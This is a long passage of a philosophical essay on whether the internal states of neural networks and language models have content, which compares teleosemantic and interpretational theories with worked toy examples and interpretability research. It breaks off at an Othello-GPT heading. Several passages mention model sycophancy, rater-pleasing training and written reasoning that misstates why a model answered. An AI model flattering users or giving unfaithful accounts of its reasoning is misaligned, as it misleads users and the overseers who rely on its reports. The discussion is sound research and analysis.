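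Papineau accepts that Swampman would have thoughts. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objected in 2020 that if there could be thoughts without a history of selection, then having thoughts doesn't consist in having such a history, and teleosemantics hasn't explained content. Papineau's reply is also less useful for neural networks, because people could actually make a small network by accident.

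### Three ways to get the same network

The toy network that sorts cats from other animals consists of seven numbers: 3, −1, −1, 3, 1, 1 and −3.5. Someone could arrive at these numbers by training a network, by copying a trained network's file, or by chance. A computer that picked each number at random from the 17 whole and half numbers from −4 to 4 would have a 1 in 17^7 chance, or about 1 in 410 million, of getting all seven in the right order. That is unlikely, but far less unlikely than Swampman. Networks made in these three ways would give the same answer for every picture.

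The copy is the easiest case for teleosemantics. It has these numbers because the original had them, and the original had them because of its training. On Millikan's theory, a copied network can inherit functions the way a copied word does. Companies that run chatbots use many copies of the same trained network, so if copying destroyed functions, hardly any network in use would have them.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a large language model that arises by accident, which they call Swamp LLM. They conclude that its states have no content, because nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a little further training would begin to change this.

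They also consider a case they call Lucky Pre-Training. One model learns to predict text and then goes through further training that rewards accurate answers. Another only learns to predict text but, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model's states have only the contents that predicting text could give them. So if both models gave the same wrong answer, an internal state could be false in the first model while the identical state in the second was not.

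No examination of the weights would reveal this difference. That isn't absurd in itself, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. But teleosemanticists still need to say what the history adds, given that it makes no difference to what the network does.

Someone could also have a computer generate random networks and keep the first one that sorts a set of pictures correctly. That network might well have the same seven numbers as the accidental network. But it would still exist because it sorts pictures correctly, which wouldn't be true of the accidental network.

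### Whether gradient descent is selection

Gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than selecting among rivals, so Neander's definition of function, which is stated in terms of ancestors and genes, doesn't apply. It also changes each weight based on a calculation of what the change would do, before the new weight has done anything.

The toy network shows why training might still give networks functions. One training step on the picture of the cat raised both output weights from 0.8 to 0.96. If the network's other numbers stay fixed, further steps on the same picture bring the output closer to the target of 0.5.

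| Steps so far | Both output weights | Output for the cat | Next change to each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.3 | +0.16 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.34 | +0.032 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.468 | +0.0064 |
| 3 | 0.9984 | 0.4936 | +0.00128 |

The changes get smaller, and the weights settle at 1, where the output is exactly right. If someone pushed both weights up to 1.2, the output would be 1.3, and the next step would bring the weights back down to 1.04. So, as long as training continues, the weights stay at 1 because of what the network does when they are at 1.

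At its core, the etiological theory explains why something persists by citing its effects, and some versions don't require a population of competitors. Garson argues that selection includes cases in which some things last and others don't, even if none of them reproduces, as when the brain keeps some connections between neurons and loses others. Gradient descent doesn't fit this description perfectly, because a weight changes by degrees instead of surviving or disappearing. But we can think of the weight's possible values as the competitors, and one value lasts because of its effects.

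The fit with Dretske's recruitment is closer. The rate at which the squared error changes with an output weight is 2 × (output − target) × the activation of the unit behind that weight. If the unit's activation were zero for the picture of the cat, the rate would be zero, and training on that picture would not change the weight. A unit therefore gains control over the output because it is active when that output is needed, much as the rat's internal state gained control over its paw. Unlike the rat's state, a unit may come to indicate something useful only during training, because gradient descent also adjusts the weights leading into it. But Dretske allowed for this, since the child in his early example develops a structure that responds to birds while learning about them.

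Shea has a theory that covers learning explicitly. It relies on what he calls task functions. Producing an outcome is a task function of a system if:

1. the system produces the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions, and
2. either the outcome has a history of helping systems like this one to evolve, helping this system to learn to produce it, or helping this organism to survive, or else somebody designed the system to produce it.

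Internal states represent things when the system performs its task by exploiting relations between those states and the world. One such relation is a correlation that holds for the same reason in old cases and new ones. In Shea's example, a certain shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria on meat and happens also to be a sign of a plant toxin on leaves. Someone who learned to avoid green meat and so avoided green leaves would be right only by luck.

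Shea illustrates the theory with a simple machine that moves along a line. Suppose a power point is at position 10 and the machine is at position 4. One internal register holds 10 and another, which tracks the machine's position, holds 4. The machine subtracts 4 from 10, gets 6, and drives forward until the difference is zero. If someone moves the machine to 13, the difference is −3 and the machine drives back. Recharging at 10 has kept the machine running, so reaching 10 is a task function. If a fault makes the position register read one too high, the machine stops at 9 and fails to recharge because the register has misrepresented the machine's position.

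Suppose an earthquake in a workshop assembles an identical machine, and a random event then changes its first register from 10 to 7. We could say that the machine has gone wrong or that it has a new destination, and nothing about it favours either description. If it had already recharged at 10 a few times before the change, we would have a reason to say that it has gone wrong. According to Shea, a simple system without such a history has no successes or failures for content to explain.

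On this view, a swamp machine has no content at first but soon acquires some, even without generations of ancestors. Shea leaves open whether a swamp human, who would be far more complex and perhaps conscious, might have thoughts from the start. That makes his answer easier to accept than the older ones, but it also means he hasn't shown that Davidson's duplicate lacks thoughts.

A trained network can meet Shea's conditions. He applies his theory to a simple network that sorts objects, and holds that one of its output units represents that the object belongs to a certain category. The toy network would also qualify if it gave the right answer for many different cats in many different conditions, because training stabilised those answers. Gradient descent therefore plays the role that Dretske's and Shea's theories give to history, although it is probably not a small-scale version of natural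 selection. It is harder to say which outcomes it stabilises.

### What text prediction selects for

During training, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and gradient descent raises the probability of the one that actually comes next. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that this training counts as the selection process that teleosemantics requires. They acknowledge an obvious reason to doubt this, which is that training does not directly reward a model for representing the world or the truth.

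The worry is older than language models. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Neural networks work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for networks the vector grounding problem. The problem is to explain how those numbers could be about the world without getting their meaning from people who interpret them.

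Harnad's solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation with another and leaves unexplained how the sensory one comes to be about anything. They instead require that a state carry information about something in the world and that a history of selection have given it the function of doing so.

They think the information is easy to find. People who live in the world wrote the training texts, so the texts carry information about it. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet they can think about it. A language model gets all of its information this way, but the example suggests that this alone doesn't prevent the model's states from being about uranium.

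Functions are harder to establish, and Coelho Mollo and Millière give separate arguments for two stages of training. They are more confident about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose people compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and training then makes the preferred answers more likely. Training strengthens the influence of states that carry information about uranium because they help the model answer questions about it accurately. The accuracy of these answers depends on uranium and not just on which words usually go together, so the states acquire the function of carrying information about uranium.

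In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that fine-tuning should make the difference between having content and lacking it, since models were already impressive before fine-tuning and it is a small part of their training. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive differs from having content, since simple organisms have states with content and a complex system might have none. This seems right, and even a late and brief stage of training can introduce a new standard of success.

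A more serious problem is that the people who compare answers can judge them only by what they believe. Suppose they are right about 95 questions out of 100. They would approve 95 answers from a model that tracked the truth perfectly, and all 100 from a model that tracked their beliefs. Training therefore favours states that carry information about what these people believe, and information about uranium only to the extent that their beliefs about uranium are true. The content *people will accept this* explains the success of such states at least as well as *this is true*. The first content still concerns something outside the text, namely people, but it isn't about uranium in the way that Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted.

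Their argument about predicting text is more tentative. There are far more descriptions of situations than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions of it. Their best example is the board-game model Othello-GPT, which developed internal states that track the board and affect its predictions. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, and note that games have unusually strict rules.

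Grindrod disagrees even with this. If a model learned from texts in a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing, it would presumably learn to predict those texts just as well. So learning to predict text doesn't seem to give a model functions that involve the world.

The example shows that a model *can* learn to predict text without tracking anything in the world, but not that a model does so when the texts are about something. Suppose many newspaper reports in the training texts describe rain in different words, and a model has a state that occurs in response to all of them and makes it expect the word "wet". The fact that rain makes streets wet explains why these reports belong together, and no particular word does. In the same way, the rattlesnake explained which sights, sounds and smells the kangaroo rat learned to respond to.

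But newspapers are sometimes wrong. Suppose that 100 reports say it rained in Lima and 10 of them are inventions. A reporter who invents the rain will also invent the wet streets, so the state helps the model to predict "wet" after all 100 reports. The 10 successes after invented reports happen for the same reason as the other 90, unlike the thirsty monkey's lucky success in finding a pool on the way to a dry stream. So on Millikan's procedure, the content should be something like *according to this text, it rained*. This content is about rain as well as words, but the state isn't false when the report is.

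This difficulty doesn't arise for Othello-GPT. The list of moves determines the position of the discs, so a transcript can't be wrong about the board in the way that a newspaper can be wrong about the weather. For the same reason, we can learn little from Othello-GPT's success about whether text prediction can give a model states that are about the actual weather.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's theory to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network assigns to words. In an earlier talk at Umeå University, Mallory started from Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that trains a small network to predict missing words from the words around them. The embeddings are a by-product of this training. Surprisingly, the embeddings for "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same direction and by roughly the same amount as those for "man" and "woman".

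Mallory argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the direction does not represent being female. Millikan's procedure supports this. One part of the network uses the embedding for "king" to predict words, and those predictions have succeeded when "king" did appear with those words. The sex of kings explains why people write as they do, but the predictions would have been just as good if people had written the same things about imaginary kings. Mallory also argues that a change in an embedding corresponds to a change in its content, as a change in the angle of a bee dance corresponds to a change in the direction of the nectar.

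Mallory's conclusion allows the states of large models to have richer content. Word2Vec has one list of numbers for "bank", whether the sentence is about rivers or money, so it has no states that could keep track of what a particular text describes. A large language model produces new activations for each passage, and these could do what the rain state does. But predicting text doesn't give a state in either model the function of being true to the world.

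Adding images doesn't automatically change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, had to succeed only at matching them. SayCan used a language model to break instructions down into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never altered the language model. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast these systems with newer ones, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what they perceive with whether their actions succeed. For such a system, dropping a cup is a failure regardless of what anyone has written or believes about it.

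A model's text may be meaningful even if its internal states aren't. Grindrod thinks theories of language suit language models better than the theories of thought that philosophers have applied to them. A speaker can use a word with its existing meaning without having established that meaning. If a model counts as using our words, its sentences containing "uranium" can be about uranium because of the word's history. That might explain how its sentences can be false, but not what any of its activations represent.

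### Content without a training history

Some philosophers want to keep functions, or something like them, while relying less on the past. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, starts from a dilemma for Dretske. If a state must correlate perfectly with its content during learning, hardly any state has content, because learners make mistakes all the time. If a weaker correlation is enough, the theory again fails to settle whether a state's content is, for example, *fly*, *prey* or *small dark speck*.

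Buckner's solution is that a state represents whatever it will tend to track more closely as the system learns from its errors. Someone may mistake a wax apple for a real one, but after biting into it they will get better at telling the two apart, so the state that the wax apple triggered was about real apples all along. On this theory, Swampman could presumably have thoughts from the moment he appears, since he would correct his mistakes as Davidson would.

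Shea's general objection to functions that depend on the future is that far too many things might turn out to be useful in some circumstances. Buckner limits the possibilities by considering only what the learner's own responses to error would lead to. That works well for an animal that keeps learning all its life, but a network's weights usually stay fixed after training. If training resumed, the result would depend on the trainer, and nothing in the network determines what the trainer would do. More pictures of foxes labelled "not a cat" would make the toy network's state track cats more closely, while labelling the foxes "cat" would make it track cats and foxes.

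Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, defines functions by their contribution to the goals of organisms, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A heart has the function of pumping because hearts regularly contribute to these goals, whatever their history. The definition also covers artefacts that organisms build and use, so a network that helps people could have a function even if its weights were an accident. But for a system's states to acquire content of their own, Piccinini requires the system to act on its environment through a body and use the results to shape its representations. The states of a model that has only ever processed text therefore seem to lack such content, even if the model has a function.

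Networks might instead get their functions as tools do, from the people who make and use them. But nobody designs the inner parts of a network, and engineers can't intend a part to do something if they have no idea what it does. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of such opaque networks therefore have no functions that come from anyone's intentions.

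The 2026 paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny plates and resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming plates. The paper argues that forming plates is therefore the minerals' function. In the same way, a network's deployment function is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a part's function is whatever it does that contributes to this. A part whose function is to carry some information misrepresents when it fails to carry it.

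Training and deployment can then give the same state different contents. Suppose a model has learned only to predict text, and has a state, K, that occurs in response to statements its training texts usually endorse. K helps the model predict what people will write. A company then uses the model to answer factual questions. K helps here too, because the model answers "yes" when K occurs, and most of what the texts endorse is true. Now suppose the texts repeat the myth that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and usually give an outdated population for a certain village.

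| Statement for which K occurs | Content from training: *texts usually endorse this* | Content from deployment: *this is true* |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True | True |
| People can see the Great Wall from the Moon | True | False |
| The village has 312 inhabitants (correct, but K occurs only because of a glitch) | False | True |

If K's content comes from training, then K works perfectly for the Great Wall, and the mistake is using a text predictor to answer factual questions. If its content comes from deployment, K is wrong about the Great Wall. The 2026 paper favors deployment functions because researchers who study the insides of models usually want to know why a model fails at the job it has now. But these researchers still have to mention the texts and the training to explain why K occurs for the Great Wall at all.

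Deployment functions also change more easily than we might expect content to. If a novelist used the same copy of the model to find out what people commonly believe, K would mean *texts usually endorse this* for the novelist and *this is true* for the company, perhaps within the same minute. Dennett's coin detector changes in the same way when it is moved to Panama, and the change is no more mysterious in a network than in a drinks machine. However, it makes K's content depend on what people want from the model, which is the kind of dependence that a solution to the vector grounding problem is supposed to avoid. Training functions avoid it better, because a copy of a model has the same training history whoever uses it.

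## What interpretational theories imply for trained networks

Teleosemanticists would prefer the content of a network's states to stay the same no matter who uses the network. On interpretational theories, content depends partly on interpretation. Dennett would interpret the whole model's behavior, while Egan would begin with the computation inside it.

### Treating a language model as a believer

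Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that she is planning a surprise party for her brother Leo on Saturday, and asks it to write him a message that will keep him free that evening. If we assume that the chatbot believes the party is a secret and wants to help Maya, we can predict that the message will suggest some other plan and won't mention a party. Nobody could reach the same prediction by working through billions of weights by hand. On Dennett's view, all it takes for the chatbot to really have beliefs is that such predictions succeed reliably in many situations and that no rival description does as well.

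*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) compares this way of talking to saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. Such remarks are harmless because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. People do ask this of chatbots, and within a conversation it often works, which is a good reason to think we learn more about a chatbot than about a watch by taking the intentional stance. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) agrees that it helps to speak of what a chatbot thinks, but urges caution. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations where a person looks at the world, finds something out and acts differently.

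The obvious rival description is that the chatbot just predicts the next word. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) object in *Deflating Deflationism* that this description fits any output, so it doesn't help us predict a particular one. Someone who knew only that the chatbot predicts words couldn't tell whether the message to Leo will mention the party.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) compares chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway called Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and they separately guessed what Wilson was thinking, nothing the ball did could lead them to agree. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can settle the matter by making the request.

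If a model's responses were inconsistent across wordings, that would count against its having a belief. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a model that researchers had edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. The belief that the tower is in Rome predicts the travel advice but not this failure. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question for language models is whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them. They found models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

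Failure in new situations can also count against attributing a belief. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a boy's father, and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son." The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some 2024 models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died in the crash. We would have predicted this mistake if we thought the model had learned the riddle, but not if we thought it was working out who the surgeon could be. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people make similar mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although it was Noah's ark. For Dennett, a few known exceptions matter little if attributing beliefs still makes prediction much easier.

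### Playing a character

Congdon (2025) raises a harder problem in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. If a user tells a model to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse immediately. It might therefore be better to say that the model writes whatever its current character would write.

Keeling and Street consider a similar question about a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict the game by attributing beliefs only to the players, including beliefs about how a ruthless queen behaves. Attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard as well would give us four minds instead of two without improving the predictions. The players' beliefs also help us predict what happens when Roberta and Callum stop playing to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that the queen has no mind of her own.

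Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because nobody corresponds to Roberta. Several copies of a model, or even different models, may write successive replies in one conversation. They also cite Marks and colleagues (2026), who discuss evidence that chatbot models behave much like models that have only learned to predict text when they are used outside dialogues. Keeling and Street therefore attribute the beliefs to the character, which exists in the conversation and can survive a change of model.

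The description of the model as playing a character still includes beliefs. To predict the message to Leo with it, we have to work out what a helpful assistant who knew about the party would write. The description predicts well within one conversation because it includes the character's beliefs, but it also predicts what happens when a user asks for a villain. Keeling and Street preferred the two-player description partly because it covered interruptions to the game, and by that standard the character description is better across conversations.

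Dennett's test supports attributing beliefs to a character while the character lasts, but gives weaker support for attributing them to the model. The case for the model having beliefs is strongest for those that all its characters need. For example, a villain who lies convincingly about the capital of France has to keep track of the real capital. Some characters may not have beliefs. Keeling and Street accept that if a user just writes "You are a pirate", we may be able to predict the resulting clichés from that instruction as well as from any beliefs.

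In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers speaks of quasi-beliefs to avoid the question of whether predictable behaviour is enough for belief. In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers says a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat qualifies. Congdon thinks this makes quasi-beliefs too easy to have, since ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. Dennett's test is stricter, because the interpretation must also do better than its rivals. ELIZA turned people's statements into questions by a few simple rules, and anyone who knew the rules could predict its replies without mentioning desires.

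### From the whole model to its parts

We made our prediction about Leo's message without referring to any activations. Two models with completely different internal workings could write the same message, so we can't tell from our successful prediction which vector in either model, if any, means *the party is a secret*. Information about the party might be spread over thousands of numbers that are also used for other things.

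We could also apply the intentional stance to parts of a network. Dennett explains a clever system as a team of stupider ones, so we could treat each part as a clerk who receives reports and responds to them. Suppose we could predict how later parts respond to a vector by describing it as the report *the party is a secret*, and this description was shorter than any list of numbers that would let us do the same. The vector would then have this content by Dennett's standard, because the description would capture a real pattern.

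But a clerk with only one job is like the frog's snap signal. If the report's only effect is to keep the word "party" out of the message, then reading it as the instruction *don't mention the party* predicts that effect equally well. For very simple parts, a description of what they compute may predict everything they do without mentioning beliefs or reports. Egan puts this kind of description in the theory proper.

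### A network that adds with waves

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The network, a transformer like those used in language models, added modulo 113. It received two of 113 symbols and had to produce a third. They trained it on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised the answers to those pairs, like a small version of Block's lookup table, and did badly on the others. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too.

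The researchers found that the network had learned to turn numbers into waves and combine them with trigonometric identities. The same method works modulo 12 if each number *n* has an angle of 30° × *n*. To add 9 and 5:

1. Find the cosine and sine of each angle. For 9, the angle is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. For 5, it is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. Find the cosine of the combined angle, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5.
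3. Find its sine, using sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. An angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60°.
4. Give each possible answer *c* a score of cos(60° − 30° × *c*). The score is highest when *c* is 2.

The numbers 1 and 3 come close, with scores of 0.87. Modulo 113, the neighbours of the right answer would score more than 0.998 on the slowest wave. The network avoids this by adding the scores from waves of several frequencies. Up to differences in the weight it gives each wave, its total score for an answer *c* to *a* + *b* is:

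score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The sum covers a few values of *k*, the frequency. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five. In the example modulo 12, adding a wave that is five times as fast gives these scores:

| Possible answer | Slow wave | Fast wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

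In 2023, however, Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design use another method, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

This network fits Egan's account well. Her theory proper would include the function, the algorithm and the activations that carry the waves, none of which involves anything outside the network. If a timer uses a version of the network that adds modulo 12, the gloss is that five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock. If a music program uses the same version and numbers the notes upwards from C, the gloss is that five semitones above A is D. From either gloss we learn what the network is useful for and why a wrong answer would matter, but neither helps explain how the network gets from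 9 and 5 to 2.

Even the numbers that the symbols stand for are partly a matter of interpretation. Suppose each symbol *n* stands for the remainder when we divide 2ⁿ by 13. The symbol 9 then stands for 5, the symbol 5 stands for 6, and the symbol 2 stands for 4. Since 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same network can be read as multiplying modulo 13. Its training examples would have been the same under either interpretation, so its history doesn't determine whether it adds or multiplies. As with Shagrir's electrical gate, Egan can be a realist about the network's causal organisation while treating the choice of mathematical description as practical.

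### Features for people and places

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported finding millions of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, these included features for Rwanda, the Golden Gate Bridge and the chemist Rosalind Franklin. Researchers have a short formula for the waves, but not for what the Franklin feature computes. They label such a feature by looking at which texts activate it and what happens when they amplify it.

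The gloss is more useful here, because without the label nobody could predict which passages the feature would respond to. Egan could still say that the label summarises correlations that belong in the theory proper. The feature correlates with passages about Franklin, and most of those passages are accurate, which helps explain why the model's answers about her are often correct. But the feature could mean *Rosalind Franklin*, *this passage is about Franklin* or *words such as "DNA" are likely to follow*, and the correlations fit all three.

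A feature's label can also suggest content the feature may not have. For example, one feature is active when the model is sycophantic. Chalmers points out that people can flatter without thinking about flattery, so this feature might reflect a habit of the model without representing anything.

The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activations after passing them through a middle layer. The middle layer has far more units than there are activations to reproduce, but training penalises using many units at once. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the original activation space, and researchers hope it will respond to only one thing. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million of these units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though the interpretations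 came from Claude itself.

Researchers choose how many units the autoencoder has and how strongly to penalise the use of several at once, and these choices affect which features they find. Suppose that the activations for a passage about Hackney, a borough of London, are (10, 1), and those for a passage about Camden, another borough, are (10, −1). Autoencoders of different sizes could describe them in these ways:

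| Features | Active for each passage | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| *London* | 1 | 1 |
| *Hackney*, *Camden* | 1 | 0 |
| *London*, *Hackney rather than Camden*, *Camden rather than Hackney* | 2 | 0 |

An autoencoder with only one unit has to use it for *London*. With two units, it can use one for each borough and make no error. The third description is equally accurate and keeps *London*, but the penalty makes it less likely because it uses two units for each passage. Researchers call this division of a broad feature into narrower ones feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own units, and Chalmers suggests a larger autoencoder might find more of the missing concepts.

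Researchers often treat feature splitting as a problem because they hope to find a network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true way to divide up a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without assuming that only one of these levels is real. Similarly, the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

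This pluralism seems right for Hackney and London, because the larger autoencoder describes the same activations in more detail. But pluralism doesn't make every set of features equally good. Williams and colleagues judge a set by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and an autoencoder might produce a unit for something that makes no difference to the network's output.

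Feature splitting is awkward for Egan's realism about vehicles. If a researcher's settings determine whether there is one vehicle for London or separate ones for its boroughs, then vehicles seem to depend on purposes too, as Mace and Roskies suspected. Egan could reply that the activations (10, 1) have the same effects on the rest of the network, whichever features we use to describe them. But that reply would again make her a realist about causal organisation in general, and would leave the choice of vehicles partly to the researcher.

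### Logging a network's thoughts

Even a complete list of a model's active concepts would leave out much of what people want to know about it. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. It also matters whether a system believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one. Philosophers call states such as beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that a war has started. Chalmers proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, that looks for these attitudes in networks.

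Its central challenge is to build a system that keeps a log of another system's thoughts. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the new goal of making that move.

Chalmers compares this with a task that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. We will probably never know that much about a person, but researchers can record every weight and activation in a network. They lack a reliable way to infer the network's attitudes from these facts.

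Existing methods solve parts of this problem. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody was looking for, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. Feng and colleagues developed a method in 2024 that finds the names and countries mentioned in a model's input and then matches them, for example to recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. It finds only the kinds of proposition that researchers have set it up to find. Some models write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer, but this reasoning often misstates why the model gave its answer, so it is not a reliable log. It is also unclear how any of these methods could reliably distinguish goals from beliefs.

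Chalmers avoids arguments about whether networks have minds by allowing generalised propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. But researchers would still need a theory of content to decide what to write in the log. For example, if a model's input is a report of rain in Lima, the entry could be *it rained* or *according to this text, it rained*.

Dennett could choose the entry that better predicts what the model does when it learns that the report was false. For Egan, the whole log would be a gloss, but it could still be very useful because safety researchers have a clear purpose in asking what a model is trying to do.

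### Whether a model has beliefs

Grzankowski and colleagues use "deflationism" for the view that all attributions of mental states to language models are mistaken. One argument for this view is that a model's outputs are just the result of multiplying matrices, so we don't need beliefs to explain them. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that neurons can explain why Fred walks to the fridge, yet most people think his belief that there is beer in it also explains this. The matrix explanation makes beliefs unnecessary only if the two explanations compete. They think there may be real competition when a model reports conscious feelings, because it learned from texts in which people describe theirs, and this could explain the report instead.

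Another argument is that language models have the wrong history. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that training on text never involves sharing thoughts with a listener, so the text they produce can't be based on any model of the reader's state of mind. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a network might learn to track what people think anyway, and that nobody has established which kind of history is necessary for which mental states. The second answer is weaker than the first, because teleosemanticists require a history of selection or learning for a definite reason, which is to explain error.

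*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models can't plausibly have the intentions that meaningful language requires. Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss a puzzle for this claim in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Models seem able to invent names for new things, such as parts of a picture they have made from typed characters. If the best explanation of how a model later uses such a name is that it intended to name that part, then on a view like Dennett's the model had that intention. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks intentions require more than successful interpretation.

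Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these undemandingly, but they are much more cautious about attributing consciousness. Their example of an undemanding account comes from Fodor, who held that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causes and effects. But a model meets this condition only if its states have content, so we would still need to know what gives them content.

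Suppose someone claims that a chatbot believes its user lives in Lima. The four theories understand this claim differently:

| Theory | What would make the claim true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Training gave states of this kind control over replies because they indicated where users live | The states gained control because they indicated which words would follow |
| Millikan | The parts of the model that use these states succeeded in training because users lived in the matching places | They would have succeeded equally well if users had lied about where they lived |
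| Dennett | Attributing the belief predicts the replies better than rival descriptions do | The chatbot recommends restaurants in Lima but gives the time in Madrid as the user's local time |
| Egan | Some state causes suitable replies, and "the user lives in Lima" is a useful description of it | No identifiable state has these effects |

A researcher could test Dennett's version of the claim by asking the chatbot questions, but would need to find a particular state inside the model to test the other three.

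## What interpretability experiments can show about representation

Researchers looking for a state that means *the user lives in Lima* usually begin with a probe, but a successful probe doesn't show that the state has that meaning. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property of a network's input. Each test is relative to a task. Suppose the task is to choose verbs that agree with their subjects. A network continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and we suspect that one of its states represents the subject as plural.

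1. The state must carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. A probe can test this.
2. The network must use that information to choose the verb. If researchers erase it from the activations, the network should get more verbs wrong.
3. The state must be able to misrepresent. If researchers replace it with the state that normally goes with singular subjects, the network should write "The keys to the cabinet is".

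Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives similar conditions but leaves out the third. Yetman also rejects Shea's link between correct representation and success, pointing out that someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using a map. However, the map has content because a mapmaker gave it some, and nobody has done this for a state inside a network. If the network always chose the opposite verb form from the one we expected, we could say either that it misuses a state meaning *plural* or that the state means *singular*, and we would need some standard of success to decide.

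The four theories require different tests. Dretske needs all three, although his notion of information is stricter than anything a probe measures. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that informational theories explain why probes are relevant to representation, and that weaker notions of information than Dretske's would connect probes to representation more directly. The second test matters most for Millikan. A state could do badly on the first test and still have content, like the vervets' eagle call that is right once in a hundred times. Dennett can attribute beliefs to a whole network without any of the tests. Egan needs the second test to establish that there is a vehicle, and would treat misrepresentation as part of the gloss.

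None of the tests measures selection during training, so the accidental copy of the toy network would get the same results as the trained one. To find out whether a state gained its influence because of what it indicated, researchers would need copies of the network from different stages of training. They could also train a second network on examples that separate two rival contents and see which content its states follow.

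### Othello-GPT

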